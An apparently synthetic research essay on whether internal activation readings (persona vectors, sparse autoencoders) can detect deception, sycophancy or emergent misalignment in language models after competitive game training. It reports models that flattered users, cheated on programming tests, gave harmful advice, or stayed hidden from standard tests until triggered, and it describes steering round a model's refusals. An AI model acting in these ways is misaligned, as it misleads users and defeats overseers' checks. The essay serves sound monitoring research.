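# Detecting Character Shifts in Language Models after Competitive Reinforcement Learning from Their Internal Activations

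## Competitive training, character and what can be read inside a model

Competitive reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it play games against other players and rewarding it for winning. In many of these games, such as Werewolf, Avalon and poker, a player can win by bluffing, hiding what it knows or turning other players against someone innocent. Researchers like these games because the rules determine who won, so nobody has to grade the conversation. After tens of thousands of games, a model may only be a better player, or it may also have become somewhat more deceptive in general, including with users who aren't playing a game.

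The usual way to find out whether competitive training has changed a model's character is to ask the model questions and score its answers. A newer way is to examine the numbers the model computes while it answers. Some patterns in those numbers track traits such as deceptiveness, malice or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and the patterns might shift before the answers change.

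### Learning from a score

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text, split into word-pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for every possible next token. To write, it draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict a huge body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on something narrower. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, something scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a faulty ChatGPT update, describes this step in similar terms. The algorithm uses only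 the score, so the reason an attempt scored well doesn't affect how the weights change.

A raw score is hard to interpret by itself, because the same score can be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheap fix, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same prompt several times (64 times in that paper), and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another:

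advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second model, typically of comparable size, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead.

GRPO also includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which may protect the model's character a little. The algorithm computes this penalty only on the text the model writes during training. If that text is all mathematics, or all Werewolf, nothing directly keeps the model close to the reference copy when it answers a question about medicine.

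### From solo tasks to games

*DeepSeekMath* trained a model on mathematics problems, whose answers are right or wrong regardless of what anyone else does. In a game, the reward depends on what the other players do, so a statement can earn reward purely through its effect on another player's beliefs.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained models on a version of Werewolf in which two werewolves, who know each other's roles, hide among four villagers. Each night the werewolves kill a player. Each day the surviving players speak once and then vote, and the player with the most votes dies. The villagers win when no werewolf is left, and the werewolves win when they equal or outnumber the villagers. One villager, the Seer, can check a player's identity each night. Another, the Witch, has one potion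 to save a victim and one to poison a suspect.

The reward comes only at the end of the game, so a werewolf is not rewarded for any particular lie. But most of its job is getting the villagers to vote wrongly. After the first night, two werewolves face three villagers. If the group votes out another villager on the first day, the sides are tied at two and the werewolves win, unless the Witch steps in.

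To apply GRPO, He and colleagues played each starting position eight times and compared the eight results. Suppose the model, playing a werewolf, wins three of them. The formula gives each win an advantage of about +1.29 and each loss about −0.77, and every speech and vote the model made in a game receives that game's advantage. After a win, a false accusation that swung the vote becomes more likely, but so does a polite and truthful remark from the same game. Their main run used 288 games per update for 180 updates, or roughly 52,000 games. Over that many games, much of the coincidence should average out, so that training reinforces whatever tends to go with winning.

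Rewards can also target deception more directly. In one experiment in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), the model plays the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf's side wins. The Minion picks somebody else to accuse, and its reward depends on how many of the other players vote for that target and not for the werewolf. Misleading the group is therefore what the reward measures, rather than just one possible way to earn it. Because two experiments that train a model on Werewolf can put quite different pressure on it, pooling their results without checking what each one rewarded would be a mistake.

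The choice of opponent also matters, because a model can beat a fixed opponent by learning its weaknesses and little else. He and colleagues mostly used a fixed opponent, Google's Gemma-3-27B. The main alternative is self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has a single model take both seats in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, with a prompt indicating which seat it is in. Because some seats are easier to win from, *SPIRAL* keeps a separate running average of results for each seat and scores each game against that average.

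Self-play complicates the study of character because, in a bluffing game, the same weights learn both to deceive and to see through deception. Any change in the model is the net result of the two. Competition also doesn't have to involve deception. In tic-tac-toe, one of the *SPIRAL* games, both players can see the whole board.

### Character, skill and role

Here, a model's character means a tendency in its behavior that appears across many settings, including ones unrelated to the training.

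Character, as used here, does not include skill. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction between what a system can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities). A model's character has changed if it now lies more when nobody asked it to, but lying more convincingly when asked is only a gain in capability.

The definition also excludes playing a role. A werewolf who claims to be a villager is following the rules of the game. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users normally talk to. In those terms, the concern is a change in the Assistant. Suppose a game-trained model writes code that fails its tests, and a user asks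 whether the code passes. If the model claims success more often than it did before the games, and is also less honest about its sources and mistakes, the change is no longer confined to the werewolf role.

Role and character can be distinct in principle and still affect each other in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's frequent goblin and gremlin metaphors to a reward that was meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality and scored creature metaphors highly. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training the mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The case shows that a habit rewarded in one role can appear outside it, though a verbal tic may spread more easily than a moral trait.

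Emergent misalignment is the reason to expect something similar for moral traits. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behavior (roughly, harmful or dishonest conduct) that results from fine-tuning, appears on prompts and in content outside the fine-tuning domain, and can't be explained by a loss of ability alone. The paper reports that in the original finding, OpenAI's GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves and advocated human eradication after being fine-tuned only on insecure code. Reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a reasoning model became broadly misaligned after a grader rewarded it for giving wrong information or writing vulnerable code. Training on successful lies might have a similar effect.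 But insecure code harms a user who asked for help, whereas Werewolf players have agreed to be lied to, so a model may well generalize differently from the two.

### Looking inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token has a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, that passes up through the stack. Each layer computes something from this list and the lists for earlier tokens, then adds the result back in. This running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the list at a given layer for a given token. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. The model computes new activations for every token it reads or writes, whereas its weights change only during training.

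If an activation had only two numbers, it would be a point on a map, and "north-east" would be a direction on that map. Real activations are points in a space with thousands of dimensions, which also has directions. Some of these directions correspond to concepts people can name. A trait direction is one along which activations shift when the model shows a trait. The projection, or reading, is a single number that measures how far an activation lies along that direction. OpenAI found one such direction in GPT-4o, tied to morally questionable characters, that became more active in emergently misaligned models.

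Activation readings are attractive because they don't require the model to say anything bad. A researcher can take one even on a request for a soup recipe. Such a reading may not reveal much, but readings are available for every token, while openly malicious answers may be scarce.

Researchers track changes during training by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points. He et al., for example, compared their model after 180 updates with the same model after 240. With enough checkpoints, researchers can run the same prompts through each one, plot the readings and the scored answers over training, and see which changes first.

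### What a behavioral test can miss

In a behavioral test, a judge scores a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts for a trait. The judge is usually another language model following a written rubric. In the standard test for emergent misalignment, the judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. Many studies ask fewer than ten questions. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which re-scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold changed the result substantially. When they replaced the single score with separate measures of eight behaviors, including deception and sycophancy, using 3,202 test items, they found models with similar overall rates that were misaligned in quite different ways.

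Better questions and judges would help with these problems, but even a careful test can miss a change if the behavior is rare. A model that misbehaves in one answer out of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of getting through a test of 1,000 answers without a failure, and will then fail about a hundred times in its first million answers to the public. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that partly addresses this. It estimates the probability that a prompt will produce a bad answer, rather than checking whether it did, and extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in the sample to the riskiest in a much larger set. When used to forecast misuse risk at 90,000 queries from only 900, it came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Behavioral testing can therefore estimate risks somewhat beyond its own sample size, and an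 internal reading has to outperform this kind of forecasting as well as ordinary tests.

Tests can also miss a change that nobody thought to look for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The updated model had done well on scored evaluations, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test that tracked sycophancy. Trait directions only partly solve this problem, since a researcher who hasn't thought of sycophancy won't compute a direction for it either.

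The character change most relevant to games is one that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the coding data. They also tested inoculation prompting, which adds a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behavior acceptable in context. Models trained this way appeared aligned on the standard questions, but prompts resembling the added statement still triggered misalignment. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the model trained on its own outputs, as in reinforcement learning.

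The rules of Werewolf look a lot like an inoculation prompt because they make lying legitimate during the game. If the comparison holds, a model trained on the game could pass every ordinary test but behave worse in a negotiation or any other setting that resembles a contest.

### The question

Could trait directions reveal that competitive training has changed a model's character before behavioral tests do? That depends on three narrower questions.

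1. Does training on games change character at all, beyond making the model better at games? If it doesn't, there is nothing to detect, and any alarm from a trait direction is a false one.

2. If character does change, do trait directions register it? A reading could stay flat while behavior gets worse. It could also move for some dull reason, for instance because the model now writes shorter or more combative sentences.

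3. If they register it, do they do so earlier than behavioral tests? The quantity to measure is the lead time, meaning how much earlier in training the internal reading raises an alarm than a behavioral test with the same false-alarm rate. Without that last condition the comparison is worthless, because an alarm that goes off at everything will always be early. The behavioral test also has to be a good one. Beating eight questions and a single judge would prove very little.

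## How a trait direction is found and read

Researchers find trait directions in two main ways. One is to pick a trait, collect answers that show it and answers that lack it, and average the model's activations over each set. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a persona vector. The other is to take a model that training has already changed and use a sparse autoencoder to find what changed most in its activations.

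### Building a persona vector

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method for finding persona vectors, and later papers follow it closely. Sun and Zhang (2026) used it in *Persona Vectors in Games* to find a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model.

Sun and Zhang first described an altruistic answer as one that puts other people's benefit first, often at some cost to the speaker, and expects nothing in return. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as giving to charity and helping coworkers. They paired each dilemma with five differently worded instructions to be altruistic and five to be self-interested, which made 500 prompts. Other researchers usually put such instructions in the system prompt, the text before a conversation that sets out how the model should behave.

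Models don't always follow these instructions, and an answer meant to be selfish may instead urge generosity. A judge model therefore scored every answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. Sun and Zhang kept a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored less. Many researchers also have the judge check that the answers make sense. *Persona Matters* (2026), for instance, sets a minimum of 50 for coherence as well as for the trait.

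Sun and Zhang then ran the surviving answers through Qwen, averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer, and subtracted the selfish average from the altruistic one. *SYNC* (2026) explains both steps. Averaging makes sense because a trait belongs to a whole answer rather than to any single word. Subtracting cancels what the two answers in a pair share, such as the subject matter, since both respond to the same question.

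The subtraction also keeps anything that regularly accompanies the trait. If altruistic answers tend to be longer or warmer than selfish ones, the vector will point partly toward length or warmth.

### From vector to reading

In symbols, with *a* for the activation to be read:

v = (mean activation on answers showing the trait) − (mean activation on answers lacking it)

reading = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖

Here a · v is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the results. ‖v‖ is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

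Suppose a layer computed only three numbers per token, and the trait is sycophancy. Two flattering answers have average activations of (4, 2, 3) and (6, 2, 5), so their mean is (5, 2, 4). Two frank answers have (2, 1, 3) and (4, 1, 1), with a mean of (3, 1, 2). Subtracting the frank mean from the flattering mean gives v = (2, 1, 2), whose length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. A new answer has an activation of (4, 3, 2), so its reading is (8 + 3 + 4) ÷ 3 = 5. The flattering mean has a reading of 6.67 and the frank mean 3.67, so the new answer lies a little less than halfway from frank to flattering.

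Suppose training moves the activation from (4, 3, 2) to (5, 3, 3). The reading rises from 5 to 6.33, close to the flattering mean. If training moves it to (4, 5, 1) instead, the reading stays at (8 + 5 + 2) ÷ 3 = 5, even though two of the three numbers have changed. A projection measures only movement along its own direction, so the sycophancy reading can stay flat while something else changes a lot.

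Sun and Zhang don't divide by ‖v‖, so in this example they would report 15 rather than 5. This is harmless if the vector stays fixed, because every reading is multiplied by the same number and a rise still appears at the same checkpoint. But readings for different traits, layers or models are hard to compare, since a longer vector produces bigger readings from the same activations. And if researchers recompute the vector at every checkpoint, the reading can rise only because the vector has grown.

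Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, do divide by the length. They also subtract the reading taken before training, then divide the change by the typical size of the original model's activations. This second division matters because that size varied about 80-fold among the models they studied.

Their seven directions, which include honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and sycophancy, also overlap. The directions for desirable traits partly align with one another and partly oppose those for undesirable traits. A fall in the harmlessness reading and a rise in the power-seeking reading therefore amount to somewhat less than two independent pieces of evidence.

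A low reading can also be hard to interpret. Sun and Zhang found that Qwen's altruism readings were about the same whether it was told to be selfish or given no instruction. Either the model was already selfish by default, or selfishness lies along a different direction and isn't just the opposite of altruism.

### Which token, which layer

Researchers also have to decide where in the text to read the activations. Averaging over the answer covers the behavior itself, but it mixes changes in what the model writes with changes in how it processes the same text. Nghiem and colleagues avoid differences in the written answer by reading the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. They build their directions at the same position, using five prompts for each trait and five against it, each combined with 30 questions. This requires no generated answers or judge, but it can miss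 traits that appear only after the model starts answering.

Every layer has its own vector, and a layer around the middle of the model or somewhat later usually works best. *Persona Matters* uses a layer about halfway through the model, while Sun and Zhang use layer 20 of 28. In Zeng, Emami and Choi's *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the best layer was most often 20 in one model and 15 in another, so researchers can't assume that the best layer in one model will be the best in another.

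The usual way to choose a layer, and to check the vector at all, is steering. The experimenter adds a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while it writes and has a judge score the result. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use this version:

new activation = old activation + c × (typical activation length) × v ÷ ‖v‖

The number c is the strength of the push, as a fraction of the activations' usual size. In the base model, a push along an "evil" vector raised the judge's evil score from 1.5 to about 13 out of 100.

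Steering shows that the direction has some influence on behavior, whereas the subtraction alone shows only that activations differ between two sets of answers. Steering too strongly can garble the output, so researchers cap the strength at a point where answers still make sense. Zeng and colleagues caution that successful steering doesn't make a vector the only or the complete representation of a trait. It also doesn't guarantee that the reading will rise whenever training strengthens the trait, since training could do so in another way.

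### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into a large stock of parts that nobody chose beforehand. It is a separate network, trained on a model's activations, and it has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, z₁ to zₘ, none of them negative and nearly all of them zero. The decoder has a fixed direction, d₁ to dₘ, for each number, and rebuilds the activation by adding the directions up in those amounts, as *BLOCK-EM* (2026) sets out formally:

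activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each direction, together with its number, is called a latent. The activation (4, 3, 2) from the earlier example might be rebuilt as 2 × (2, 1, 1) plus 1 × (0, 1, 0), with every other latent at zero. Training pushes the network to rebuild activations accurately from only a few active latents. Under that restriction, many latents come to represent something people can recognize, such as a topic, a tone or a type of speaker.

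Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. It has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active on any one token. They collected the activations by running the base model (GPT-4o before OpenAI turned it into a chat assistant) on 136 billion tokens of text. To interpret a latent, they read the passages that activated it most and had another model propose a description.

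### Comparing GPT-4o before and after

Wang and colleagues wanted to know what changes inside a model during emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight domains, from health to car maintenance, and separately on insecure code. This gave them nine misaligned models to compare with the original. Their procedure, a form of model diffing, had four steps:

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and averaged each latent's activation over the text.
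2. They ranked all 2.1 million latents by how much their activation had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000. They took the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers, tuned the strength for each so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and ended up with ten.
4. They interpreted those ten from the text that activated them.

The ten are listed here with the strongest first.

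| Latent | Rank by rise in activation | Text it is associated with |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | Satirical bad advice that encourages reckless or unethical schemes |
| Sarcasm/satire | 31 | Sarcastic tone in reported speech |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic dialogue |
| "What not to do" | 340 | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
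| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Fan fiction based on popular franchises |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | Narrative in mixed genres |
| Understatement | 249 | Events played down in stories |
| Scathing review | 269 | Snarky negative reviews |
| First-person narrative | 573 | Reflective prose and dialogue |

Nine latents rose more than the toxic persona latent, and none of them was on the final list. A big rise is therefore weak evidence that a latent matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the procedure on four open models and also found that a latent's rank didn't predict its effect under steering. Most of the latents with the largest changes were related to things like prompt format and conversation structure.

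The toxic persona latent, the direction for morally questionable characters mentioned earlier, is the best studied of the ten. On web text it is most active on quotations from such characters. One of the top passages quotes two Second World War prisoners joking about the mansions one of them had fired on. In chat logs it activates on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and especially on those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation is higher on a randomly chosen jailbreak than on a randomly chosen ordinary request 96% of the time. The individual words where it peaks are often harmless, so it seems to track what sort of character is speaking over a long passage. Steering GPT-4o with it makes the model sound like a comic-book villain who wishes for control over everybody's lives.

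Three of the other latents are about sarcasm. The sarcastic advice latent is most active on long passages of deliberately terrible advice, the sarcasm/satire latent on descriptions of other people's sarcasm, and the sarcasm in fiction latent on sarcastic remarks by characters in stories. In chat logs, all three respond to instructions to be sarcastic. The models had learned to give bad advice in a serious tone, and a lot of web text like that is satire, which may explain why sarcasm appears alongside malice. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated the sarcasm in fiction latent more than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and also gave more absurd answers.

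Training may turn such latents up because doing so is an easy way to fit bad advice. When Wang and colleagues artificially activated the toxic persona latent in the original GPT-4o, without any further training, the model became better at predicting the text of every bad-advice dataset and worse on almost all of the good-advice ones. In some of their experiments, the latent's activation rose during training while the misalignment score was still zero.

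Training a model to win at Werewolf may strengthen a latent other than the toxic persona latent. When the same team trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests and repeated the comparison with prompts about deception, they found a latent that is active on conversations in which one character lies to another. Steering with this latent, but not with the toxic persona latent, made the model more likely to answer confidently when the question required a tool it didn't have. Monitoring a game-trained model with only the toxic persona latent could therefore easily miss a shift toward deception.

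### A latent that falls

Ranking latents by how much their activation rises leaves out those whose activation falls. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, covers the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. OpenAI calls the one that fell furthest the "assistant persona" latent.

Several observations support the label. In chats, the latent is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and no other latent is as active there. On web text, it activates on instructional, explanatory writing similar in tone to ChatGPT's default. Turning it up makes the model give clear, neutral, practical advice, while turning it down makes its answers more whimsical and abstract.

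It also has a strong effect on behavior. Turning it back up brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model. Several other latents that restored good behavior were also related to answering questions or giving advice. Many of these latents did little when OpenAI turned them down in the original model, whereas the toxic persona latent causes misalignment when turned up in the original model and reduces it when turned down in the misaligned ones. OpenAI interprets these results to mean that the misaligned-persona features drive bad behavior, while the assistant features protect against it.

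OpenAI speculates that taking on any new persona involves suppressing the default one. If that's right, the assistant latent's activation should fall whenever a model plays a werewolf, even if its character hasn't changed. A reading taken afterwards, on an ordinary request, would be more useful.

### Naming a trait or searching for one

Persona vectors take little compute and need no extra network, but a researcher has to name the trait first. With model diffing, researchers can find traits nobody had named. For example, they used it to connect insecure code with fan fiction and scathing reviews, a link few people would have guessed in advance.

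The search in GPT-4o was easier because the 44 prompts were already known to expose the problem. To see how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues ranked the latents again using only examples from the training data. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm latents ranked between 45th and 73rd, so someone reading through the top 100 would have found all four. But Wang and colleagues still needed a behavior to measure to find out which latents affect behavior. For a game-trained model, the equivalent would be to compare latents on game transcripts and then guess which behaviors to test.

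That reading takes a lot of work and judgment. Vetter and colleagues went through the top 200 latents for each training domain and picked 126 candidates across their four models, mostly based on the latents' descriptions. About a fifth of these candidates produced misaligned answers under steering. Latents drawn at random from the same pools almost never did, which suggests the descriptions are informative but far from reliable. The method also requires an autoencoder, so Vetter and colleagues were limited to models of 7 to 27 billion parameters for which somebody had released one.

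Long training runs raise a further worry, because a sparse autoencoder trained before the games can describe the model only in terms of the latents it already has. Wang and colleagues point out that their fine-tuning was brief, so the model's representations probably stayed much the same, and that longer training might call for other tools. Training on tens of thousands of games could be long enough for this to matter. It seems sensible to use both methods, with persona vectors for the traits people already worry about and model diffing for unexpected changes.

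### Where the directions come from

Both methods depend on a direction keeping its meaning while the model trains. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this over pretraining, the initial training on text prediction, which is far longer than any fine-tuning run. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. A model at that stage doesn't follow system prompts, so they described a character instead ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm...") and had the model continue the text. They extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints.

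Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist even earlier, but the method can't find them until the model writes coherent sentences. The evil vector's effect had leveled off by about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end.

Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chat model after supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Most of the suppression of the evil and sycophantic traits came from the preference training, and the reinforcement learning added little. These results are mildly encouraging for using trait directions during reinforcement learning, though none of the training involved playing against an opponent.

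The directions changed during pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their counterparts at the end, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions score close to 0. Their content also shifted, with sadism becoming a larger part of the evil answers over time. Most of the change happened early, and vectors from neighboring checkpoints stayed similar. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results, except that evil vectors extracted before it had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its chat version.

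Other evidence also suggests that fine-tuning draws on directions that already exist. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of directions extracted from a model before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. The result comes from one model in which misalignment was weak to begin with.

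Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of writing these directions might come from. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the latents that cause misalignment. The highest-ranked documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and control, and much mocking opinion writing. Fine-tuning on such documents didn't make models coherently misaligned, but models fine-tuned on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material gave coherently misaligned answers up to about 10% of the time. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant role rather than create a new one.

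Researchers can extract a direction once, before training starts, and use it at every checkpoint, as Nghiem and colleagues do, so that all the readings are on the same scale. It would still be worth extracting the direction again after the last game and checking its cosine similarity with the original. If the similarity is low, a flat reading is weak evidence that the trait hasn't changed.

### An audit of 53 traits

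Most studies cover only a handful of traits, but Zeng and colleagues tested the persona-vector method on 53, using Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They drew 17 traits from how clinicians talk to patients, 8 from elementary teaching and 9 from work as an AI agent. The other 19 were general traits such as sarcasm and evil. For each trait, a judge scored the model's answers from 0 to 100, first without steering and then at increasing strengths.

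A trait is natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points from it. A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points. A trait is intractable if it starts below 70 and its score barely changes with steering, or if the recipe fails to produce a usable vector. Qwen had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable and 1 intractable. Gpt-oss had 29 natural, 18 steerable and 5 intractable, excluding evil, for which the recipe failed completely. All nine agent traits were natural in both models.

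These labels depend only partly on the vectors. A trait can't be labeled natural if its unsteered score is below 70, or steerable if it is above 70, so that score determines most labels. Zeng and colleagues predicted the labels from unsteered answers alone with 92.5% accuracy for Qwen and 88.5% for gpt-oss. They also used gpt-oss, one of the models they tested, as the judge, and didn't compare their vectors with random ones of the same size.

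Steering revealed how easily a trait can be brought out, which ordinary answers don't show. Two traits that are equally absent from a model's normal behavior can respond very differently to the same amount of steering. Exaggeration increased the most in both models. Hallucination also ranked near the top in Qwen, and sycophancy in gpt-oss. Zeng and colleagues didn't train the models to test whether training also brings out such traits more readily.

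When Zeng and colleagues used a system prompt to ask gpt-oss for evil answers, the model refused, so they had no evil answers to average. They instead extracted the vector from a publicly available version of the model that someone had fine-tuned to be amoral, and added it to the original. The original's evil score rose to about 62 out of 100 at the best setting. Where the model still refused, it did so partway through its written reasoning, after noting that it was heading toward harmful content. So its earlier refusals to act evil on request did not show that it lacked a direction for evil. This matters for monitoring because the standard recipe may fail in a well-defended model on the traits people most want to track, and researchers may have to extract the direction from a related model with weaker safeguards.

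## Fine-tuning experiments in which internal readings moved before behavior

The best evidence that an internal reading can give early warning comes from OpenAI's work on GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues found that a small amount of bad training data raised the activation of the toxic persona latent while the model still scored zero on their misalignment test. However, they varied the amount of bad data, not the length of training. When another team tracked both readings and behavior during training, the two usually crossed their thresholds at the same checkpoint.

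### How much bad data it takes

The test has 44 prompts that might bring out bad behavior. Ten are about health, such as a request for help with a hangover. Others ask for ways to make money quickly, for political opinions, or for what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge model rates each valid answer from 1 to 5 for how evil it is, and a 4 or 5 counts as misaligned. To count as misaligned, an answer has to show an intent to harm or control people, or promote something illegal or unethical. Wishing for more power isn't enough. Wang and colleagues replaced incoherent answers with fresh ones, and they read a sample of the high-scoring answers from every model they called misaligned.

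They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad answers. One series mixed secure and insecure code, and the other mixed correct and subtly incorrect health advice. With health advice, the test detected misalignment once 25% of the examples were bad. With code it took 75%, and even then the misalignment was mild. The toxic persona latent had already risen substantially in both series at 5%.

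The sarcasm latents were less sensitive. They changed smoothly as the share of bad data grew, but Wang and colleagues found them less useful for spotting bad training data.

### Dose and time

Each point in the mixture experiment is a separate model at the end of training. The model trained on 5% bad code finished with a raised latent and a misalignment score of zero, and it never went on to fail the test, so there is no lead time to measure. Judged against the test, an alarm based on the latent during that run would have counted as a false alarm.

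The mixed-data result can still support an argument about when the latent rises during training. If 300 bad examples can raise it in a mixture, perhaps the first 300 can do so in a run on purely bad data, when training is only 5% complete. But the mixture also contains 5,700 good examples, which pull the model the other way and may be what keeps its score at zero. Without them, a model might start giving misaligned answers almost as soon as the latent rises.

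Wang and colleagues tracked the latent over time in one experiment, but while misalignment was being removed rather than as it emerged. They took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on good data. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with correct health advice. The latent's activation fell broadly in line with the score, but with health advice it didn't return to its original level. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the remaining activation may have reflected a real problem.

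### Checkpoint by checkpoint

Nghiem and colleagues measured lead time directly during supervised fine-tuning of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and took readings along their seven trait directions. At the same checkpoints, the model answered 72 open-ended questions and GPT-4o judged the answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the usable answers (about five out of 72) were misaligned.

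They combined seven readings into one alarm by fitting a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the misalignment rate from changes in the readings. They fitted a separate forest for each language model, using training runs on four datasets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and ordinary mathematics. The alarm goes off when the predicted rate exceeds 6%. They then tested it on runs with three other datasets.

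The detector missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and gave 5 false alarms on the 251 safe ones. The choice of directions mattered, because the same method missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints with random directions and 36.9% with directions for qualities such as humor and formality. A single "evil" persona vector missed 8 dangerous checkpoints but gave 64 false alarms. A sparse autoencoder with 256 latents missed at least 31.8%, although this is weak evidence about OpenAI's autoencoder, which has 2.1 million latents.

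It gave much less advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm and the behavioral test compared as follows:

| When the alarm went off | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before behavior crossed the 6% threshold | 4 |
| At the same checkpoint | 16 |
| After behavior crossed the threshold | 4 |

The internal readings triggered an alarm a median of zero and a mean of 0.4 training steps before behavior changed. The largest average lead was ten steps, or one checkpoint, for Llama 3.1 trained on risky financial advice. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the readings are mainly useful for deciding, with little compute, which checkpoints need a full behavioral test.

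However, the design may have hidden some of the alarm's lead. Fitting the alarm to predict the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint in effect trained it not to go off early. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so some were arguably early warnings. A lead shorter than ten steps would also be hard to detect. On the other hand, some misaligned answers had presumably appeared before the rate passed 6%, so a more sensitive behavioral test might have detected the shift before the alarm did. The comparison also didn't set the alarm and the behavioral test to the same false-alarm rate, which is necessary to measure lead time fairly.

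A separate experiment shows why the size of a shift is a poor warning sign by itself. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and other copies on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama, the harmless training moved the readings 72% as far as the dangerous training did. Yet across the four models, harmless training produced misalignment rates of at most 0.46%, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for dangerous training. Their alarm mostly distinguished the two because it used the pattern across all seven readings. It missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and gave false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones. Training on tens of thousands of games would probably also move a model's readings a long way, whether or not its character got worse.

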